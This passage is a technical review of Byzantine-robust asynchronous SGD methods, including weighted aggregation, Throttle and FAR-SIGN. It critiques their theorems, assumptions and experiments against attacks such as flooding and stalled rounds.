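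Dahan and Levy also write that no earlier method for asynchronous Byzantine training had an error that vanishes as the number of updates grows. This seems too strong, because the bound for BASGDm also vanishes if all workers' data follow the same distribution, as they do here, although it is a bound on the gradient norm, not the loss.

The theorem holds only for convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global minimum. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not. The definition of weighted robustness does not depend on convexity, so the aggregation rules can also be used with other methods.

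### Tests with simulated arrivals

The experiments nevertheless trained small neural networks to classify images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three runs for each setting. The order in which updates arrived was simulated. Honest workers were numbered, and each worker's chance of reporting next was proportional to its number or to the square of its number. Byzantine updates arrived at regular intervals, set to produce the intended λ.

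| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Workers | Byzantine | λ | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted and ordinary rules | 17 | 8 | 0.3 or 0.4 | flipped labels, flipped signs |
| With and without trimming | 9 | 1 or 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | these two, A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires |
| Double momentum, ordinary momentum, plain SGD | 9 | 4 | 0.4 | flipped labels, flipped signs |

Weighted rules had higher test accuracy than unweighted ones throughout, and trimming improved the weighted rules in various settings. Double momentum did about as well as ordinary momentum, and plain SGD generally did worse than both. Dahan and Levy plot these results as curves and don't state the final accuracies.

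The design of the first comparison favours the weighted rules. Eight Byzantine workers out of 17 are 47% of the workers but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, so the Byzantine share was larger for the ordinary rules than for the weighted ones. Each honest worker's chance of sending an update was proportional to the square of its number, so the fastest sent 81 times as many updates as the slowest. At λ = 0.3, the slowest sent about one update in 400. Some of the MNIST tests had the opposite arrangement, with one very fast Byzantine worker among nine, but they compared weighted rules only with each other.

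The programs also differed from the method in the theorem. A worker gave its newest gradient a fixed weight of 0.25 instead of 1/s, and the server gave the newest w a fixed weight of 0.1 in the average x. With a fixed weight of 0.25, and noise that does not depend on the model, the variance of a worker's vector stops falling at one seventh of σ², however often the worker reports. The average x also does not slow down as training proceeds. These differences may explain why double momentum had no clear advantage over ordinary momentum, and they mean the experiments do not test the predicted rate.

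The assumption on λ also permits Byzantine updates to arrive in a burst instead of at regular intervals. If the first 6,000 updates are honest, a Byzantine worker can send the next 4,000 in a row without exceeding λ = 0.4. Honest vectors still hold 60% of the weight, but the server receives no new ones for 4,000 steps. An honest worker whose smallest delay is 10 would then have a delay above 4,000, so K would have to exceed 400. Only the limit on delays restricts such a burst. Dahan and Levy acknowledge that concentrated Byzantine updates delay the honest ones and can severely degrade performance.

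### When the attackers are the fast ones

The method assumes that the Byzantine share stays below λ but does not enforce this limit. The server accepts every update and adds 1 to the sender's weight each time, so faster workers gain more influence whether or not they are honest. The assumption therefore excludes flooding, an attack that Otsuka and colleagues later tested the method against.

If two of nine workers are Byzantine and four times as fast as the rest, they hold 8/15 of the weight, so the weighted median returns whatever value they agree on. The ordinary median of the nine stored vectors would stay within the range of the seven honest ones. Weighting therefore helps against many slow attackers but hurts against a few fast ones, and attackers have little reason to be slow because they can skip the computation.

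The weights also never expire. Suppose attackers send 6,000 of the first 10,000 updates and then stop. Each new honest update triggers another step, but the attackers' last vectors still hold most of the weight, so they determine the weighted median until the honest workers have sent 2,000 more updates.

The assumption fits faulty machines better than attackers, since there is no reason to expect a broken processor to report more often than a working one. When workers hold different data, weighting also favours the data of the fast workers. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all workers draw from the same distribution.

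An operator who knows an upper limit on f can check part of the assumption, because the server counts every worker's updates. If the f busiest workers have sent less than half of all updates, then λ is below one half no matter which workers are Byzantine. With nine equally fast workers, two of them Byzantine, any two send 22% of the updates, so the check succeeds. In the experiment with 17 workers and λ = 0.3, the eight busiest sent about 85% of the updates, so the server could not have confirmed the assumption even though it was true.

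## Limiting each worker's weight without a known maximum delay

In Dahan and Levy's method, a worker gains weight with every update it sends, which helps an attacker who floods the system with updates. Throttle, a method from Otsuka and colleagues in September 2026, instead gives repeated gradients from one worker less and less weight. They object that earlier theory avoids the flooding problem by assumption. Their theorem assumes neither a known maximum delay nor a limit on the Byzantine share of updates. The proof extends a 2022 argument about training without attackers.

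### Rates that do not depend on the longest delay

*Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that depends on the number of workers instead of the maximum delay. To motivate it, the paper uses an example in which one worker needs a microsecond per gradient and another needs a second. The slow worker's gradients have a delay of a million steps, so older bounds, which grow in proportion to the maximum delay, become a million times worse, even though 99.9999% of the gradients have no delay.

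Their proof compares the real model with an imaginary one that the server never computes. The imaginary model includes each gradient as soon as a worker starts work on it, while the real model includes it only on arrival. The two models therefore differ only by the m − 1 gradients that the other workers still owe. If no gradient is longer than G, the distance between the models is at most

η · (m − 1) · G

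however late those gradients are. The imaginary model has no delays, so the usual proof for SGD applies to it with a small correction. After T steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order

m · L · Δ / T + √(L · Δ · σ² / T) + (m · L · Δ · G / T)^(2/3)

where Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. With a learning rate of at most 1/(4Lτ) for a gradient with delay τ, Mishchenko and colleagues can do without the limit G. They then have to assume that delays are independent of the data, which fails if, for example, long texts take longer to process.

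Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, obtained similar rates at the same time. They start from the average delay, which stays close to the number of workers even when the maximum is huge. At most half of all gradients can be later than twice the average, so a server can drop these and lose at most half of the work. (Their proof sketch sets the cut-off at the average itself, but more than half of the gradients can exceed the average.)

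These arguments do not cover Byzantine workers. Clipping would restore the limit on gradient length, but the imaginary model also includes the Byzantine gradients. Under flooding, nearly all of the gradients may be Byzantine. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the imaginary model can then be arbitrarily bad, in which case the real model's closeness to it does not help.

Dropping late gradients even helps the attacker. In the earlier example with four honest workers and an attacker that sends 100 gradients per second, the honest gradients have a delay of 103, while most of the attacker's have none. The average delay is 4, and a server that dropped every gradient with a delay above 8, twice the average, would use only the attacker's gradients.

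### Shrinking weights within a round

Throttle divides training into rounds, and a round ends once every worker has delivered at least one gradient. The server still makes a step on every arrival, but it multiplies the learning rate by a weight. A worker's first gradient in a round has the weight 1/m, its second 1/Q, its third 1/Q² and so on, where Q is a fixed number above 1. (Otsuka and colleagues write q.) However many gradients a worker sends, its total weight in the round stays below

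1/m + 1/Q + 1/Q² + … = 1/m + 1/(Q − 1)

With 25 workers this cap is 10.04 for Q = 1.1, 2.04 for Q = 1.5 and 0.14 for Q = 11.

In the earlier example, two workers need one second per gradient and a third needs ten. A round lasts ten seconds, so each fast worker delivers ten gradients per round and the slow worker delivers one.

| Method | Cap per worker | Weight of each fast worker | Weight of the slow worker | Slow worker's share |
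|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous SGD | none | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Throttle, Q = 1.1 | 10.33 | 6.09 | 0.33 | 2.7% |
| Throttle, Q = 1.5 | 2.33 | 2.28 | 0.33 | 6.8% |
| Throttle, Q = 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Throttle, Q → ∞ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |

At Q = 1.1 the slow worker has less influence than in plain asynchronous training. Its only gradient has a weight of 0.33, while a fast worker's second gradient has a weight of 0.91. The low starting weight makes the workers' first gradients together count as one ordinary synchronous step, but it also makes a worker's next gradients weigh more than its first. With 25 workers and Q = 1.1, a worker's gradients don't weigh less than its first until the 35th.

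A cap alone therefore does not keep attackers in the minority. Suppose each honest worker sends one gradient in a round while f attackers flood the server. The honest workers have the larger total weight for certain only if

f / (Q − 1) ≤ (m − 2f) / m

For five attackers among 25 workers, this requires Q to be at least 9.3. With a smaller Q, the honest workers can keep up only if many of them also send repeated gradients.

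### Restarts and single-input clipping

At the end of a round, the server sends the current model to all the workers, which abandon any unfinished gradients. The first gradients of the next round therefore all belong to the same model, and there is exactly one from each worker, as in synchronous training. This wastes the work on up to m − 1 unfinished gradients per round.

The first gradients still arrive one at a time, so Otsuka and colleagues use centred clipping, with the average of the previous round's first gradients as the anchor. They also prove robustness for a new rule that replaces any gradient too far from the anchor with the anchor itself. For repeated gradients, the server has no anchor and only shortens those above a maximum length.

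In the worked example for the theory, the clipping radius is 2G. The anchor and every honest gradient have norm at most G, so every honest gradient is within 2G of the anchor and clipping leaves it unchanged. But this radius is too wide to meet the usual definition of robustness, which requires the rule to return the honest gradients' common value when they all coincide. Even then, one Byzantine gradient can shift the average by at least 2G/m. A narrower radius avoids this only if the anchor is close to the honest average.

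### From synchronous to asynchronous training

As Q grows towards infinity, the weight of repeated gradients goes to zero. Only the first gradients move the model, and they add up to one robust synchronous step, so the theorem reduces to the known rate for synchronous robust SGD.

As Q falls towards 1, repeated gradients keep almost their full weight. Without attackers, Otsuka and colleagues recover nearly the rate that Mishchenko and colleagues proved for plain asynchronous SGD. They measure progress in effective steps, T_eff, where each round counts as one step for all its first gradients, plus the weights of the repeated ones. They state that T_eff approaches the number of arrivals T in this limit. By their own formula, however, it approaches

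T − (m − 1) · R

where R is the number of rounds. The difference is small only if rounds are long. When all workers are equally fast, a round ends before anyone can deliver a second gradient, so T_eff is T/m, and Throttle is synchronous training whatever the value of Q.

### The error that remains

Theorem 1 bounds the expected squared length of the gradient at a model drawn at random from the run. Most of the bound shrinks as T_eff grows, but one part does not:

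(c · δ · σ² + G² · f² / (Q − 1)²) · θ

Here θ is R/T_eff, the number of rounds divided by the number of effective steps. The term cδσ² comes from the robust rule and also appears in synchronous training without momentum. The other term comes from the Byzantine workers' repeated gradients. Each Byzantine worker's repeats have a total weight below 1/(Q − 1), and clipping limits each gradient's length to G. Together, the f Byzantine workers can therefore shift the model in a round by an amount proportional to η · G · f/(Q − 1).

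The proof uses two imaginary models to separate this shift from the effect of delays. The first removes the delays, as in the 2022 argument, and the second also replaces the Byzantine gradients with honest ones. The distance between the two stays limited within a round, and each restart resets both to the real model.

The bound holds however large the attackers' share of the gradients is, which is an advance over a theorem that assumes a Byzantine minority of updates. However, it gives no useful information for the values of Q in the experiments. The theorem assumes that no honest gradient is longer than G, so the squared gradient can never exceed G². With five attackers, f²/(Q − 1)² is 2,500 for Q = 1.1 and 100 for Q = 1.5. The factor θ reduces the error term, but with 25 workers a round can contain at most 1 + 24/(Q − 1) effective steps, which is 241 for Q = 1.1 and 49 for Q = 1.5. Even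 in the best case, the remaining error is therefore about 10G² for Q = 1.1 and 2G² for Q = 1.5, both above the G² limit that the theorem already assumes.

The term falls below G² only if Q exceeds 2, or about 20 if the proof's constant factor of 34 is included. At Q = 20, a worker's repeated gradients have a combined weight of about 0.05, so training is nearly synchronous. Momentum would not remove the term, because it persists even when the honest gradients contain no noise, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge.

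The assumption on G is also demanding, because the bound must hold for every honest gradient, including its noise, and not only on average. Koloskova and colleagues call bounded gradients unrealistic in many cases, since G is often large. The theorem sets the clipping length for repeated gradients to G, which leaves honest ones unchanged. The experiments with attackers used a length of 1, which also shortened many honest gradients, and the proof does not cover this case. The theorem's learning rate also depends on T_eff and θ, which the server knows only after training.

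### Five attackers on MNIST

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small image classifier on MNIST with simulated arrivals and compared Throttle with Kardam, BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD. Five workers were Byzantine, out of 25 according to the main text but 20 according to the appendix. Every run ended after 16,000 honest gradients, about four passes over the data.

Without attackers, the best settings of Throttle and μ²-SGD both reached 99.2% accuracy, BASGDm reached 99.1% and Kardam only 70.3%. The flooding attackers sent vectors of length 10, either always in the same random direction or in a new one each time. They sent between one third and 94% of all gradients, so the total number of arrivals ranged from 24,000 to 260,000. Throttle stayed accurate throughout, while several other methods became severely less accurate. Throttle did better than BASGDm against the fixed direction, and better than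 μ²-SGD with the geometric median against both kinds of flooding.

Centred clipping probably contributed little to these results, because its radius was 100 and vectors of length 10 would normally have passed through unchanged. The protection must have come mainly from the shrinking weights and from clipping repeated gradients to length 1.

In tests of four standard attacks, one third of the gradients were Byzantine. Throttle was competitive in most of these tests but did badly against Fall of Empires, in which attackers send −6 times the average honest gradient. It reached 59.6% and 61.5% in its two settings, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for μ²-SGD with the geometric median. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum, which both of those methods use, and choosing a better clipping length would narrow the gap.

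A rough calculation shows why the clipping length matters. Of three gradients, two are honest with length g and one is Byzantine with length 6g. The server shortens the Byzantine gradient to length 1 if it is longer. Ignoring noise and differences in weight, the sum points downhill only if 2g exceeds 1, so the attack succeeds once the honest gradients are shorter than 0.5. A smaller clipping length would delay this but slow early training.

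None of the flooding tests combined a high sending rate with a well-chosen direction. A random direction in a space of 66,230 parameters is usually nearly orthogonal to the gradient, whereas a Fall of Empires vector points directly against it. This attack already reduced Throttle's accuracy by almost 40 percentage points at a Byzantine share of one third, and a flood of such vectors could reduce it much further. The results therefore show robustness only to cruder flooding than the theorem allows.

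### Least squares without attackers

A second experiment compared the methods without Byzantine workers. Forty workers fitted a linear model with 400 parameters to random data, with the naturally occurring delays described earlier. BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD used averages instead of their robust rules, and Throttle used no clipping. Each method could compute up to 32,000 gradients, including those that Throttle abandoned at restarts. The table gives the average gap to the lowest possible loss near the end of training, with the learning rate tuned for each method.

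| Method | Learning rate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle, Q = 1.5 | 3.17 | 0.0000026 |
| Throttle, Q = 1.1 | 1.59 | 0.0000071 |
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 0.50 | 0.00014 |
| Synchronous (minibatch) SGD | 0.20 | 0.0035 |
| BASGDm | 5.04 | 0.0070 |
| BASGD | 5.04 | 0.0089 |
| μ²-SGD | 0.125 | 0.018 |

The three earlier robust methods made less progress per gradient than synchronous SGD. The comparison does not count the time synchronous SGD spends waiting, so the buffered methods may still finish sooner. Throttle did best, which Otsuka and colleagues attribute to the larger learning rate that shrinking weights permit. They describe Q = 1.1 as the best setting, but Q = 1.5 did better in their own figures, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

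They then made one worker sleep for 100 times its computing time after every gradient. This barely changed Throttle's progress per gradient. But that worker still supplied 1.7% of all gradients, compared with an equal share of 2.5%, so the server received its gradients only moderately less often than average.

### A worker that never replies

Throttle does not require a known maximum delay, but its server cannot end a round until every worker has replied. If one worker never replies, the round never ends and the weights never return to their starting values. At Q = 1.5, a worker's 21st gradient has a weight of 1/3,325, and later ones have even smaller weights. Each of the other workers can add no more than 1/m + 1/(Q − 1) to the total weight, so the model soon stops changing.

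Suppose one of five workers sends nothing, the loss is w²/2, the model starts at w = 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. At Q = 1.5, the other four workers have a combined weight of at most 8.8. Even if all their gradients are honest, fresh and unclipped, the model stops at about w = 4.1, however long training continues. A single Byzantine worker can therefore stop training by sending nothing, and an honest phone that its owner has switched off has the same effect.

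This does not contradict Theorem 1, because its bound is stated in effective steps. T_eff stops growing when a round stays open, so the bound still holds but no longer improves. Zeno++ and AFLGuard have a similar gap, since their guarantees are stated in terms of accepted gradients only.

A worker that replies rarely also slows training. With 25 workers and Q = 1.5, a round has at most 49 effective steps. If one worker replies only every 10,000 arrivals, T_eff is at most about 0.5% of T. So the maximum delay still affects how fast T_eff grows, even though it no longer appears in the formula. But in the results for plain asynchronous SGD, one such straggler does almost no harm.

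The preprint gives no rule for ending a round early in its main text or appendices. A deadline would be the simplest fix, but it would impose a strict maximum delay. Every restart makes the workers abandon their unfinished gradients, so an honest worker that always needs longer than the deadline would never deliver one. Ending a round after m − f replies would exclude consistently slow workers in the same way.

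### Small fixed steps instead of rounds

FAR-SIGN, which Paul and colleagues published in May 2026, has no rounds that a silent worker could keep open. Its theory uses a random delay bound τ for each run instead of a known maximum. An attacker cannot enlarge a step, so the model moves by at most about τ times the step size during a delay of τ steps. This drift shrinks with the step size.

Paul and colleagues prove that FAR-SIGN converges with probability 1 to the set of models with zero gradient, even when the loss is not convex. After n steps, the average size of the gradient is of order n^(−1/4+ε) for any small ε > 0. Halving it takes roughly 16 times as many steps, which is about the usual rate for SGD on such losses. But the bound is also proportional to m · d^(3/2) when workers report on every parameter. With the m = 51 workers and d = 79,510 parameters in their experiment, this factor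 exceeds a billion, so the bound describes how fast the gradient shrinks but not how large it is.

Each worker can also report only the slope of the loss along one fixed direction, so the server stores one number per worker instead of d. The directions must overlap enough that no group of f workers can outweigh the rest. If worker k has direction a_k, this means that for every nonzero vector x, the sum of |a_k · x| over any f workers must be smaller than the sum over the others. With two parameters, for example, four workers with directions (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (−2, 1) can tolerate one attacker.

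The assumption that delays never exceed τ is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every worker is equally likely to report next. If arrivals are independent and workers compute on the model they last received, every worker's delay will eventually exceed any given number of steps, so no finite τ can bound the delays in an endless run. The longest delay grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so a slightly weaker assumption would probably be enough for the proof.

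The MNIST experiment did not test the effect of delays, because each worker computed its estimate on the current model. The workers estimated slopes from loss values alone. FAR-SIGN's workers estimated 64 coordinates at a time, while the other methods reconstructed and combined vectors with all 79,510 coordinates, so much of FAR-SIGN's speed advantage comes from doing less computation.

Paul and colleagues call FAR-SIGN the first fully asynchronous robust method that needs neither buffers nor server data. μ²-SGD already fit that description, unless its stored vectors count as buffers. Unlike Throttle, the basic form of FAR-SIGN has no defence against flooding.
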